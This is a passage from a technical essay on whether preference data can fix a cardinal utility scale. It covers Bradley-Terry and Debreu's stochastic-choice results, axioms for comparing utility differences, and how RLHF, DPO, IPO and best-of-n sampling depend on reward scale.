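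Options that a person always chooses are a bigger problem for this view. Davidson and Marschak point out that people always take six cents over five, and always take $5,000 over nothing. If equal frequencies meant equal differences, the extra cent would be worth as much as the $5,000. They therefore assume that every choice probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. This assumption applies to every pair in the set of options, including pairs the person is never asked about. They consider restricting the theory to pairs on which people waver, but they don't make the necessary changes to the axioms, which they think might not be trivial. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a frequency of 100% would require an infinite difference in utility.

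### What the frequencies determine when the link is known

If the developer knows F, each choice probability gives a difference in utility, because *u*(*a*) − *u*(*b*) = F⁻¹(P(*a*, *b*)). These differences can be added, so a chain of comparisons linking two options determines the gap between them. For *n* options, *n* − 1 pairs that connect them all are enough to identify the utilities up to one additive constant, and every further pair can be used to test the model.

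This seems to give more than a cardinal scale, which leaves both the zero and the unit free, but the unit here is the size of the noise. Suppose a second annotator values the three answers the same way but judges them with twice as much noise. The log-odds halve to 1 and 0.5, so this annotator picks B over A 73% of the time and C over B 62% of the time. A Bradley-Terry fit then puts the second annotator's utilities half as far apart, although B still lies two thirds of the way from A to C. A gap of 1 in the fitted utilities means that the annotator picks the better answer at odds of 2.7 to 1, but it doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of benefit.

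In RLHF, no chain of comparisons connects answers to different prompts, so each prompt keeps its own zero, but the prompts share a unit if the noise is equally large on all of them. A developer could then use choice frequencies to compare an improvement on one prompt with an improvement on another, which would not be possible with separate standard gambles for each prompt. But very large ratios are hard to measure directly from frequencies. In Whitfill and Slocum's example, a medical correction is worth 500 times as much as a small improvement. Even if annotators pick the small improvement only 52% of the time, its log-odds are 0.08, so the correction would need log-odds of 40, and annotators would reject it less than once in 10¹⁷ choices. A developer could in principle measure such a gap through a long chain of intermediate answers, each slightly better than the last.

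Even when the link is known, we still have to decide which numbers to average. As Baccelli and Mongin note of difference representations in general, one can exponentiate the utilities and replace differences with ratios, so the strengths *v* describe the frequencies as well as the utilities *u* do. The strengths of A, B and C are in the proportion 1 : 7.4 : 20.1, so B is about a third of the way from A to C. A developer would therefore choose the lottery if they averaged strengths, but B for certain if they averaged utilities. RLHF averages *u*, but we cannot tell from choices between sure answers whether *u* or *v* is the right quantity to average. Someone who relies on choice frequencies must also assume that the same utility governs choices between sure answers and choices between lotteries.

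### What the frequencies determine when the link is unknown

Suppose the developer doesn't want to assume a logistic or a normal curve, and knows only that some increasing link exists. The frequencies then reveal only which differences are larger:

*u*(*a*) − *u*(*b*) ≥ *u*(*c*) − *u*(*d*) exactly when P(*a*, *b*) ≥ P(*c*, *d*).

A function *u* with this property is a strong utility, or a Fechner representation.

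For three options, Davidson and Marschak show that a strong utility exists exactly when the frequencies satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. This means that if a person picks *a* over *b* and *b* over *c* at least half the time, they must pick *a* over *c* at least as often as the larger of those two frequencies. The person in the example passes, since 95% is more than 88%. But the test leaves B's place largely open. B lies more than halfway from A to C, because the step from A to B is larger than the step from B to C, and it lies below C, because C is better. With A at 0 and C at 1, every value strictly between 0.5 and 1 fits, because the developer can always draw an increasing link through the three frequencies. These values fall on both sides of 0.6, so the developer can't choose between the two systems.

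More answers can narrow the range. Davidson and Marschak call an option a stochastic midpoint between two others if the person picks the first over the midpoint as often as they pick the midpoint over the second. Since equal frequencies mean equal differences, a midpoint lies exactly halfway between the other two in utility, whatever the link. The developer could proceed as follows:

1. Find an answer D that is a midpoint between A and C. Its utility is 0.5.
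2. Find a midpoint E between D and C. Its utility is 0.75.
3. Find a midpoint H between D and E. Its utility is 0.625.
4. Offer B against H. If the person picks B more than half the time, *u*(B) is above 0.625.

In that case B's utility is higher than the other system's average of 0.6, so the developer should choose the system that gives B for certain, if averaging this utility is the right way to compare them. This argument doesn't depend on the shape of the link.

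### Debreu's theorem

The economist Gerard Debreu gave general conditions for a strong utility in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958). In Davidson and Marschak's statement of the theorem, all probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1, P(*a*, *b*) and P(*b*, *a*) add up to 1, and three further conditions hold:

- *The quadruple condition.* If P(*a*, *b*) ≥ P(*c*, *d*), then P(*a*, *c*) ≥ P(*b*, *d*).
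- *Solvability.* If a probability *q* lies between P(*c*, *a*) and P(*b*, *a*), some option *d* satisfies P(*d*, *a*) = *q*.
- *Continuity.* P(*x*, *z*) depends continuously on P(*x*, *y*) and P(*y*, *z*).

A strong utility then exists and is unique up to a positive affine transformation.

The quadruple condition is the one that puts real demands on behaviour. Applying it a second time, with *b* and *c* exchanged, gives the converse, so each inequality holds exactly when the other does. Any strong utility must satisfy it, because adding *u*(*b*) − *u*(*c*) to both sides of

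*u*(*a*) − *u*(*b*) ≥ *u*(*c*) − *u*(*d*)

gives *u*(*a*) − *u*(*c*) ≥ *u*(*b*) − *u*(*d*). For example, suppose a person picks *a* over *b* 80% of the time and *c* over *d* 70% of the time. If they also pick *a* over *c* 60% of the time but *b* over *d* 65% of the time, no utility function can account for the four frequencies, whatever link the developer chooses.

Uniqueness depends on solvability, which requires a rich set of options. If two functions both represent the frequencies and both assign 0 to A and 1 to C, they must agree on the midpoint between A and C, then on the midpoints at 0.25 and 0.75, and so on through ever finer subdivisions. Both functions also put the options in the same order, so any other option lies between the same neighbouring midpoints on both scales. As the subdivisions become finer, the gap between those midpoints shrinks towards zero, so the functions must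 agree on that option too. The developer can then observe the link by plotting each choice probability against the difference in utility, and check whether the curve is logistic.

With only a few options, this argument fails because the midpoints may not exist. It is also harder to show that a strong utility exists. Davidson and Marschak note that the quadruple condition does not guarantee one, even for fairly small finite sets. If the options are known, the developer can check whether all the inequalities between differences have a solution. A general condition for finite sets, cited by He and Natenzon, rules out certain cycles of inequalities between probabilities. None of these tests makes the utility unique.

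How much this matters for a chatbot depends on the prompt. Essays can differ by small degrees, so for many pairs of essays a developer might find a third that falls near the midpoint between them. When the prompt asks for a country's capital, few answers fall between the right one and a wrong one.

The mathematics behind the theorem also applies beyond choice frequencies. In *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (2013), a 1960 essay that appeared online much later, Debreu used a single geometric result to study cardinal utility in three situations. In the first, the options involve chance, as lotteries do. In the second, the act of choosing involves chance. In the third, the options consist of independent parts. The early experiments in reward learning combined the last two situations.

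### How reward learning adopted the model

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) brought the logistic formula into modern reinforcement learning. They trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari video games without access to the game's score. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's behaviour and marked which was better, or marked the two as equal or incomparable. A network learned from these judgments to assign a reward to each moment of behaviour, while the agent trained to maximise that reward. Between fifteen minutes and five hours of human judgments were enough for most of the tasks, and about an hour was enough to teach new behaviours, such as a backflip.

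To connect momentary rewards with choices between clips, Christiano and colleagues added up the rewards over each clip. If R₁ and R₂ are the two sums, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is

*e*^R₁ / (*e*^R₁ + *e*^R₂).

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with sums of rewards as utilities. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo ratings of chess players, in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. On the common logistic version of that scale, a gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. In the three-answer example, B would be rated about 350 points above A, and C about 170 points above B.

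Christiano and colleagues also changed the link, because people make careless mistakes even on easy comparisons, while the plain logistic formula predicts that errors become extremely rare as the gap grows. They assumed that the person responds at random 10% of the time, which makes the predicted probability 0.05 + 0.9 times the logistic one and caps it at 95%. This limits how much a careless mistake on an obvious pair can affect the fit. Under the plain formula, the penalty for such a mistake keeps growing with the gap.

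The plain and modified formulas give very different gaps for high frequencies. A frequency of 94% corresponds to a gap of 2.8 under the plain formula and 4.5 under the modified one. In the example, refitting the steps from A to B and from B to C with the modified formula moves B only from 0.67 to 0.69, but the model now predicts that the person will pick C over A 93% of the time instead of 95%. The observed 95% alone would imply an infinite gap between A and C under the modified formula. The assumed rate of careless errors therefore matters most for pairs on which people choose most consistently.

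Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, kept the formula and added recordings of experts playing the games. The combined method beat imitation alone in most of the nine games. They state that the scale of the reward model is arbitrary because it learns only from comparisons. Every 100,000 steps, they shifted and rescaled the rewards to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05. Christiano and colleagues had also normalised their rewards. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues chose 0.05 by experiment because training was very sensitive to the size of the rewards.

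The logistic link gives the fitted rewards a unit, which is the noise in the judgments. Rescaling discards this unit but preserves the ratios of differences, so the rewards still served as a cardinal scale. However, their spacing may not have come from choice frequencies. In most of their experiments, Ibarz and colleagues replaced the human annotator with a program that always chose the clip with the higher true score, and Christiano and colleagues ran similar tests. Such choices contain no noise from which to infer the size of a difference in score.

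Adding rewards over a clip offers another source of information. Suppose one clip contains the moments *w* and *z*, and another contains *x* and *y*. Preferring the first clip means that

*r*(*w*) + *r*(*z*) > *r*(*x*) + *r*(*y*),

which rearranges to *r*(*w*) − *r*(*x*) > *r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*). This is the same algebra that extracts differences from even-chance lotteries, with addition over time in place of averaging over chances. Even error-free choices between clips can therefore carry some information about the size of a difference, as long as the value of a clip really is the sum of its moments.

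### What current practice keeps

Language-model training still uses the logistic link. According to Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, the usual training objective is to minimise −log σ(*r*(preferred answer) − *r*(rejected answer)), averaged over the recorded pairs, where σ is the logistic function. Economists call this a binary logit model. Direct preference optimisation uses the same link and expresses the reward in terms of the probabilities the policy assigns to the answers.

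Unlike the early experiments, this standard objective has no constant error rate, and it assigns one reward to a whole answer instead of adding up rewards over its parts. Because annotators compare whole answers, they provide no comparisons of sums from which to work out differences in reward. The spacing of the rewards therefore depends on the logistic link and on how the network generalises from one pair to another. Developers also rarely ask one person to judge the same pair repeatedly. The network has to infer a frequency from similar pairs judged by different people, so the "noise" includes disagreement between annotators.

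Rawat adds that the comparisons identify differences in reward only where the data cover them. The last step of RLHF shifts the policy towards answers with high rewards. If training succeeds, annotators will prefer many of the new answers to the original model's almost every time. At such frequencies, the inferred difference in reward depends heavily on the assumed link between reward differences and choice frequencies.

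## The view that comparisons of differences fix the scale

The person in the example judges the step from A to B to be larger than the step from B to C. Lotteries provide this kind of information only with further assumptions about attitudes to risk, and choice frequencies only with further assumptions about noise. A developer could instead ask the person directly for many such judgments and look for a utility function whose differences match them.

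### From Pareto's transitions to a theorem

Before Pareto, economists who hoped to measure utility wanted more than a ranking of differences in utility. According to Bocconi University's *Were Jevons, Menger and Walras Really Cardinalists*, all three looked for a unit of utility and for ratios between utilities. A person can rank Pareto's "transitions" between baskets of goods by the gain in satisfaction without such a unit.

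Pareto had set this ranking aside, but others took it up. In 1926 the Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch wrote such comparisons as a relation among four baskets, without working out which axioms the relation had to satisfy. Oskar Lange claimed in 1934 that a consumer who can rank transitions as well as baskets has a cardinal utility function, but Baccelli and Mongin report that his proof was unsound. In 1936 the mathematician Franz Alt put axioms on the relation and proved one of the first representation theorems, which state when numbers of a given form can represent a person's judgments. Moscati finds in *How Cardinal Utility Entered Economic Analysis during the Ordinal Revolution* that the debate intensified between 1934 and 1938, and concludes that cardinal utility entered economics during the ordinalist revolution, not before it.

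Suppes and Winet did not know of Alt's work when they wrote *An Axiomatization of Utility Based on the Notion of Utility Differences* (1955). They wanted a theory of difference comparisons as general and precise as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of lotteries. Suppes returned to the problem with David Krantz, R. Duncan Luce and Amos Tversky in the first volume of *Foundations of Measurement* (1971), which contains the standard version of the theorem.

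### The relation and its axioms

Write *ab* for the step from outcome *a* to outcome *b*, and *ab* ≽ *cd* for the judgment that the step from *a* to *b* is at least as large as the step from *c* to *d*. Between steps, ≻ means "strictly larger" and ~ means "equal". The aim is to find a measurable value function, a function *u* such that

*ab* ≽ *cd* if and only if *u*(*b*) − *u*(*a*) ≥ *u*(*d*) − *u*(*c*).

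A step to a worse outcome has a negative size, so it counts as smaller than any improvement. The step *aa*, from *a* to itself, has size zero. An outcome *b* is at least as good as *a* exactly when *ab* ≽ *aa*, so the relation includes the ordinary ranking.

The 1971 theorem derives such a function from five axioms. *Implicit Smooth Ambiguity* (2026) names all five in order to apply the theorem to a problem about uncertain probabilities:

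| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Weak order | *ab* ≽ *cd* or *cd* ≽ *ab*; if *ab* ≽ *cd* and *cd* ≽ *ef*, then *ab* ≽ *ef* | The person can compare any two steps, and the comparisons are transitive. |
| Reversal | If *ab* ≽ *cd*, then *dc* ≽ *ba* | If one step gains at least as much as another, undoing it loses at least as much. |
| Concatenation | If *ab* ≽ *de* and *bc* ≽ *ef*, then *ac* ≽ *df* | Joining two steps gives at least as large a step as joining two others that are no larger. |
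| Solvability | If *ab* ≽ *cd* ≽ *aa*, then *ax* ~ *cd* and *yb* ~ *cd* for some *x* and *y* | The person can mark off a smaller step inside a larger one, starting from either end. |
| Archimedean condition | Every chain of equal upward steps between two fixed outcomes is finite | Enough copies of a small improvement will exceed any large one. |

If a person's judgments satisfy all five, a measurable value function exists and is unique up to a positive affine transformation.

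Solvability requires the set of outcomes to be rich enough to contain *x* and *y*. The other four axioms follow from the existence of *u*. Concatenation, for example, follows from adding the inequalities *u*(*b*) − *u*(*a*) ≥ *u*(*e*) − *u*(*d*) and *u*(*c*) − *u*(*b*) ≥ *u*(*f*) − *u*(*e*). The *u*(*b*) and *u*(*e*) terms cancel, leaving *u*(*c*) − *u*(*a*) ≥ *u*(*f*) − *u*(*d*).

People can still break this axiom. Suppose someone can't see any improvement from *a* to *b*, or from *b* to *c*, and so judges both steps equal to staying put. Concatenation then requires the step from *a* to *c* to be no improvement either. But the person may notice the improvement when the two steps are combined, and then no measurable value function fits the judgments. *Basic Measurement Theory*, a 1963 chapter by Suppes and Joseph Zinnes, treats this as an important limitation of difference systems, because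 the axioms make indifference transitive.

Köbberling (2006), in *Strength of preference and cardinal utility*, found simpler and more general axioms, from which the earlier derivations of cardinal utility follow as corollaries. Baccelli (2023), in *Ordinal utility differences*, restates her theorem, replacing the reversal axiom with two conditions that are easy to check in an interview. First, staying at one outcome must count the same as staying at any other, so *aa* ~ *bb*. Second, if the step from *b* to *a* is at least as large as the step from *b* to *c*, then the step from *d* to *a* must be at least as large as the step from *d* to *c*, for any other outcome *d*.

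### Comparisons that a ranking already implies

Paul Samuelson objected to concatenation in 1938 because he saw no reason in advance why anyone's preferences should obey "this arbitrary restriction". Baccelli replies that a ranking of outcomes alone implies many comparisons of steps, and that those comparisons obey concatenation.

If C is better than B and B is better than A, the step from A to C is larger than the step from A to B, because it also includes the step from B to C. Every increasing transformation of the utility numbers preserves this comparison. Any upward step also exceeds any downward step, and if one downward step contains another, it is the greater loss. Baccelli proves that the comparisons implied in these ways satisfy reversal, concatenation and the Archimedean condition, as well as both conditions in Köbberling's theorem. They are not complete and generally violate solvability.

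When two steps join four different outcomes, the outcomes can be ranked in 24 orders, and in 16 of them the ranking settles which step is larger. The ranking leaves this open in the other eight, where both steps go in the same direction and either lie one after the other or partly overlap.

An ordinalist therefore can't dismiss every comparison of differences as meaningless, or claim that concatenation has no place in a ranking. The ordinalist can still reject completeness, the assumption that the remaining comparisons also have answers. Those are the comparisons that matter to the developer. The ranking of A, B and C implies that the step from A to C is the largest, but it doesn't order the steps from A to B and from B to C, and the choice between the two systems depends on their relative size.

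A person may also be able to compare only some of the remaining steps. *Multiutility representations for incomplete difference preorders* (Pivato, 2012) gives conditions under which a family of utility functions represents such incomplete judgments. One step is then at least as large as another when it is at least as large under every function in the family. If the person only ranks the options, the family contains every increasing transformation of a single function. Each further comparison can remove some functions, and the scale becomes cardinal when all the remaining functions are positive affine transformations of one another.

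### Measuring with a chain of equal steps

To measure outcomes under the five axioms, a developer can build a ruler:

1. Choose a small upward step that starts at A.
2. Find an outcome such that the step to it from the end of the first step equals the first step. Continue in the same way past B and C.
3. Count how many steps it takes to reach B and how many to reach C.

Suppose B lies between the sixth and seventh marks and C between the tenth and eleventh. With A at 0 and C at 1, B's utility is then between 6/11 and 7/10 (about 0.55 and 0.70). This range includes 0.6, the average of the developer's other system, so the developer can't yet tell which system has the higher average. If the developer halves the step and finds B between marks 13 and 14 and C between marks 20 and 21, the range narrows to between 13/21 and 14/20 (about 0.62 and 0.70). The whole range is now above 0.6, so the system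 that always gives B has the higher average, if the measurable value function is the right quantity to average.

The same count shows why the scale is unique. Let *u* and *v* both represent the person's comparisons, and rescale each so that A gets 0 and C gets 1. Suppose B lies between marks *m* and *m* + 1 of some chain, and C between marks *n* and *n* + 1. All the steps in the chain have the same size under *u*, say *s*. Hence *u*(B) is between *ms* and (*m* + 1)*s*, while 1 is between *ns* and (*n* + 1)*s*, which together imply

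*m*/(*n* + 1) ≤ *u*(B) ≤ (*m* + 1)/*n*.

The bounds don't depend on the size *s*, so *v*(B) must lie between them too. The bounds are less than 2/*n* apart, and *n* grows as the steps get finer, so *u*(B) and *v*(B) must be equal. The same argument works for any other outcome. Undoing the rescaling leaves *u* and *v* related by a positive affine transformation.

The proof needs chains with smaller and smaller steps, which solvability provides. If some step is smaller than the current one, marking it off inside the current one splits that step into two parts, one of which is at most half its size. If no step is smaller, every other step is exactly a whole number of copies of the current one, and the Archimedean condition ensures that this number is finite.

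Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, compare such a chain to the centimetre marks on a ruler. They criticize Fechner, whose sensation scales inspired the use of choice frequencies, for treating just noticeable differences as equal steps without empirical evidence. When people compare steps directly, they judge whether the steps are equal, and the developer can check those judgments for consistency. If *b* is midway between *a* and *c*, *c* is midway between *b* and *d*, and *d* is midway between *c* and *e*, then *c* should also be midway between *a* and *e*. According to *Basic Measurement Theory*, experimenters who asked people to bisect intervals between sensations seldom made this check.

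The check matters because small errors build up along a chain. Suppose a person calls two steps equal whenever neither is more than 10% larger than the other. If they compare each new step only with the one before it, the tenth step could be 1.1⁹ (about 2.4) times as large as the first. Comparing every step with the first would keep all of them within 10% of it.

### When there are only a few outcomes

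Three answers are too few to form a chain. With A set at 0 and C at 1, the person's single judgment places *u*(B) between ½ and 1. Choice frequencies gave the same range when the link was unknown, and that range does not settle the developer's choice.

Suppose the developer adds an answer D that is better than C, and sets *u*(A) = 0 and *u*(D) = 1. Write *b* and *c* for the utilities of B and C. The person now makes three judgments:

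- AB is larger than CD. So *b* > 1 − *c*, or *b* + *c* > 1.
- CD is larger than BC. So 1 − *c* > *c* − *b*, or *c* < (1 + *b*)/2.
- AB is smaller than BD. So *b* < 1 − *b*, or *b* < ½.

The points (*b*, *c*) that satisfy all three inequalities fill the inside of a triangle with corners (⅓, ⅔), (½, ½) and (½, ¾). The ranking alone allows every point with 0 < *b* < *c* < 1, a region 24 times as large. The judgments therefore exclude most of the possible scales, but the remaining scales can still lead to different decisions for the developer. If *b* = 0.40 and *c* = 0.65, the system that gives C with probability 0.6 and A otherwise averages 0.39, so B is better. If *b* = 0.40 and *c* = 0.69, it averages 0.414, so B is worse.

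More questions about these four answers won't help. There are six upward steps among them, which make 15 pairs of steps to compare. The ranking settles nine pairs, and the three judgments settle the other six. From largest to smallest, the steps are AD, AC, BD, AB, CD, BC. Every point inside the triangle gives this order, so even a perfectly consistent person's responses to every question do not identify a cardinal scale.

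Judgments of equality are more informative. If the person judges AB equal to CD instead of larger, then *b* + *c* = 1, and the triangle shrinks to its edge between (⅓, ⅔) and (½, ½). If they also judge CD equal to BC, only the corner (⅓, ⅔) is left. Each independent equality removes one free number, so *n* outcomes require *n* − 2 of them once the developer has fixed the zero and the unit. *Unique finite difference measurement* (1988) studies the combinatorial problems in determining which sets of equalities and inequalities are enough to fix the scale.

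Extra outcomes can help even if the person never finds two steps exactly equal. Suppose the developer adds an answer E between A and B, and the person judges that the steps from A to E and from E to B are each larger than the step from B to C. The step from A to B is then more than twice the step from B to C, so B lies more than two thirds of the way from A to C. The triangle's corner at (⅓, ⅔) moves to (0.4, 0.6), and B for certain is better than the other system on every remaining scale.

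A developer who can choose the outcomes can also fix the scale with a small set of them. *Basic Measurement Theory* describes finite sets in which all neighbouring outcomes are equally far apart. The scale for such a set is unique up to an affine transformation, and the set can then be used to measure other outcomes, much as a chemist uses a set of standard weights. The developer places each new outcome between two neighbours in the set, and closer spacing gives a more precise measurement.

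For finite sets without equal spacing, it is hard to say when a measurable value function exists. The chapter cites a proof by Dana Scott and Suppes that no simple finite list of axioms picks out all the finite sets of comparisons that have such a function. The five axioms avoid this difficulty by assuming a rich supply of outcomes.

### Signed and absolute differences

Suppes and Winet's 1955 theorem concerns the absolute difference |*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*)|, which ignores direction. One of their axioms makes the step from *x* to *y* equal to the step from *y* to *x*, for every *x* and *y*. This suits distances, which are the same in both directions, and judgments of similarity, for instance between colours. But Baccelli and Mongin point out that, as a statement about preference, the axiom would make a person indifferent between moving up the utility scale and moving down it.

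The axiom does not damage the resulting utility function, because Suppes and Winet also assume an ordinary ranking of the outcomes. The ranking gives the direction of each difference, and combining it with the absolute size recovers the signed comparisons. But the axiom fails when the relation is interpreted as a choice between exchanges, as Suppes and Winet themselves proposed. Someone who prefers C to A will gladly swap A for C but refuse to swap C for A, so choices between exchanges depend on the sign that the axiom removes. Later axioms use reversal instead, which makes *yx* as large a loss as *xy* is a gain.

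### Ratios in place of differences

Even with signed steps and a rich set of outcomes, the scale is cardinal only relative to the format of differences. As with choice frequencies, one can exponentiate the utilities and replace differences with ratios. If *v* = 2^*u*, then

*ab* ≽ *cd* if and only if *v*(*b*)/*v*(*a*) ≥ *v*(*d*)/*v*(*c*).

The numbers *v* account for all the person's comparisons as well as *u* does, but they place B closer to A.

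Physical measurement allows the same freedom. Putting two objects together on a balance normally corresponds to adding their weights. *Basic Measurement Theory* observes that one could instead exponentiate the weights and multiply them, which is mathematically just as valid. Baccelli and Mongin likewise do not think the need for a format undermines the claim that utility differences represent preference differences.

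They are right for that purpose, since both formats give the same results about which steps are larger. But neither the comparisons nor choice frequencies show whether a developer should average *u* or *v*.

### Introspection and choice

Economists' oldest complaint about these comparisons is that nobody can observe them. Lionel Robbins, a defender of ordinalism, admitted that he could make them. The Mises Institute's *Utility Theory* recounts that he preferred a Rembrandt to a Holbein far less than he preferred a Holbein to a Munnings. But if Robbins had picked the Rembrandt from a gallery, an onlooker would have learned only that he ranked it first. In a 1935 comment on Lange, R. G. D. Allen had already argued more generally that acts of choice cannot express the assumption that people rank increments of preference, so only introspection or asking people about their experience can support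 it.

Suppes and Winet gave two replies. One was that in fields such as welfare economics there was "little reason to be ashamed of direct appeals to introspection". The other was that Allen was wrong about choice. They described three procedures for a person who already owns *x* and *z*. In each, the step from *x* to *w* counts as at least as large as the step from *z* to *y* if the person makes a certain choice:

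| Procedure | What the person does | What the developer must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Pays at least as much to replace *x* with *w* as to replace *z* with *y* | People pay more for larger gains in utility, and their attitude to money does not depend on which items they hold. |
| Work | Works at least as much for the first replacement as for the second | The same, with effort in place of money. |
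| Exchange | Swaps *x* for *w* when they could instead swap *z* for *y* | The value of each item does not depend on the other item. |

Suppose someone would pay $5 to replace A with B and $3 to replace B with C. We can infer that the first difference in utility is larger, but not that it is five thirds as large. Suppes and Winet need only assume that payment rises with the utility difference, not that it is proportional. Baccelli and Mongin find two further, substantial assumptions in this procedure. Because money is not one of the original outcomes, the real options are combinations of an item and a sum of money. The person must rank the sums in the same way whichever item goes with them, and some sum must exactly make up for the difference between any two items.

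The exchange procedure does not use money. Suppes and Winet imagine a housewife who owns none of six appliances of similar price. An experimenter gives her a toaster and a waxer, then offers to swap either the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. If she swaps the toaster, the difference in value to her between the waffle iron and the toaster is at least as large as that between the blender and the waxer. A sequence of such offers could compare every pair of differences.

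Suppes and Winet also report Donald Davidson's observation that the housewife's choice is an ordinary preference between two pairs of goods. If she swaps the toaster, she ends up with the waffle iron and the waxer, and if she swaps the waxer, she has the toaster and the blender. Her choice yields a difference in utility only if, as the procedure assumes, the utility of a pair is the sum of the utilities of its parts.

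The sums then rearrange into differences, as they did for even-chance lotteries and video clips. This additivity fails when goods complement or replace each other. Someone who owns a toaster and a blender may decline to swap the toaster for a mixer because the mixer and the blender do similar work, even if a mixer alone would be much better than a toaster alone. Baccelli and Mongin think exchanges can avoid the separability problem that affects money, but Davidson's observation implies that exchanges need a similar assumption.

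A developer could adapt the procedure by giving a user weak answers to two unrelated questions and offering to improve one. The answers would be unlikely to affect each other's value, so the user's choice would show which improvement they valued more. Comparing the step from answer A to answer B with the step from B to C is harder when all three answer the same prompt. The user would start with A and B, then choose between improving A, which would leave two copies of B, and improving B, which would leave A and C. A second copy of B would be worth nothing, so the developer would need to replace it with an equally good answer to a different prompt.

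Another difficulty is that nobody volunteers for an exchange for the worse, so an experimenter would have to force the person to give up one item or the other. Baccelli and Mongin reply that standard experiments on lotteries are just as artificial, and that a forced choice is still a choice. The experimenter can also avoid forcing such choices by offering only improvements and using the reversal axiom to infer how the person compares losses. The experimenter would have to carry out the chosen exchange to give the person a reason to answer truthfully, but the same is true of experiments on lotteries.

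Baccelli and Mongin cautiously conclude that preferences between sure outcomes can support a cardinal utility function that is based on choice and also represents preference differences. They deny that lotteries or choice frequencies can do this, because the axioms in those cases do not refer to preference differences. Their defence is mainly conceptual. They assert that each axiom for difference comparisons makes sense as a statement about preference, but do not go through them one by one. They also quote Luce and Suppes, who wrote in 1965 that they knew of no experiment that had tried such methods of measuring utility differences.

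The contrast between choice and introspection is weaker in reward learning than it was for Allen. A shopper takes home the basket she chooses, but an annotator who marks the better of two answers usually has no use for either. The annotator is reporting a judgment, as she would be if she compared two differences between answers, and developers who ask annotators how much better an answer is already collect both kinds of report. A developer who trusts annotators to rank answers but not to compare differences therefore needs evidence that people are worse at comparing differences.

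## The view that ranking is enough, and when scale changes the trained policy

A developer who only has to find the best answer to a prompt can skip these measurements. In best-of-*n* sampling, a chatbot drafts several answers, a reward model scores them, and the user sees the draft with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters. Suppose the chatbot writes four drafts, each of which is A, B or C with probabilities of 20%, 70% and 10%, and the reward model scores C highest and A lowest. The user sees C if at least one draft is C, which happens 34% of the time (1 − 0.9⁴). They see A only if all four drafts are A, which happens 0.2% of the time, and otherwise they see B. These probabilities are the same whether the scores for A, B and C are 0, 4 and 9 or 0, 2 and 3.

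### Order consistency

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, turn this observation into a general standard for reward models. They call a learned reward *r̂* order-consistent if it ranks any two answers as the true reward *r* does, so that

[*r̂*(*y*) − *r̂*(*y*′)] · [*r*(*y*) − *r*(*y*′)] > 0.

A learned reward that ranks answers correctly is an increasing transformation of the true reward. Sun and colleagues argue that this is enough for methods that search among sampled answers. The Bradley-Terry objective is harder to meet because it also requires predicting how often annotators will choose each answer.

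Sun and colleagues make a weaker assumption about annotators, which is that they err less often as the gap between two answers grows. The error rate can fall along a curve of any shape, and the Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models are special cases. As a simpler alternative, they train an ordinary classifier that takes one answer at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison, and they use the classifier's log-odds as the answer's score. They tested this against Bradley-Terry in more than 12,000 training runs and found it effective.

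The argument works as long as the developer can pick the top answer to each prompt and nothing else competes with that aim. It fails, for example, when a developer can generate only eight drafts for two prompts and must decide how to divide them. Extra drafts should go to the prompt where they improve the answer most, and a ranking of the answers to each prompt doesn't determine which prompt that is.

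### Optimising choice probabilities

Some developers keep the training step but drop the latent utility. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, describe a family of objectives that start from the choice probabilities themselves. The policy π produces an answer *y*, a fixed comparison policy μ produces an answer *y*′, and training maximises

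E[Ψ(P(*y*, *y*′))] − β · KL(π, π₀),

where Ψ can be any function that never decreases.

RLHF belongs to this family. Let Ψ be the log-odds, Ψ(*q*) = log(*q*/(1 − *q*)). If the Bradley-Terry model holds, Ψ(P(*y*, *y*′)) equals *r*(*y*) − *r*(*y*′). Averaging over *y*′ leaves *r*(*y*) minus a constant, so the optimal policy is the same as in RLHF. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also has this optimum.

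When reward differences are log-odds, a small change in choice probability near certainty means a large change in reward. Raising the probability from 99% to 99.9% increases the reward gap about as much as raising it from 50% to 91%. If annotators always choose *y* over *y*′, the gap is infinite. The penalty for always giving *y* is −β log π₀(*y*), which is finite, so the trained policy never gives *y*′, whatever the value of β.

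This can also happen by accident. Suppose annotators would choose *y* 80% of the time, but the data contain only three comparisons of the pair. All three will favour *y* about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51), and when they do, the best-fitting gap is infinite. Azar and colleagues think that RLHF suffers less from this problem than DPO, which has no reward network, because in practice RLHF's reward network underfits such data and its gaps stay finite.

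Their remedy, identity preference optimisation (IPO), sets Ψ(*q*) = *q*. The reward for an answer is now its average probability of beating an answer from μ, which lies between 0 and 1, so a near-certain choice can no longer overwhelm the penalty. IPO needs no reward model either. For each recorded pair, it takes the policy's odds of giving the preferred answer rather than the rejected one and divides them by the same odds under π₀. It then uses a squared error to pull the logarithm of this ratio towards a finite target, 1/(2β). *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) credits this squared error with keeping the policy near π₀, which DPO's loss fails to do.

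The protection is incomplete, according to *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023). IPO controls the ratio between the probabilities of the two answers in a pair, but a policy that gives them 10% and 5% has the same ratio as one that gives them 2% and 1%. If the data contains too few pairs, the policy can move the remaining probability to answers that nobody has compared.

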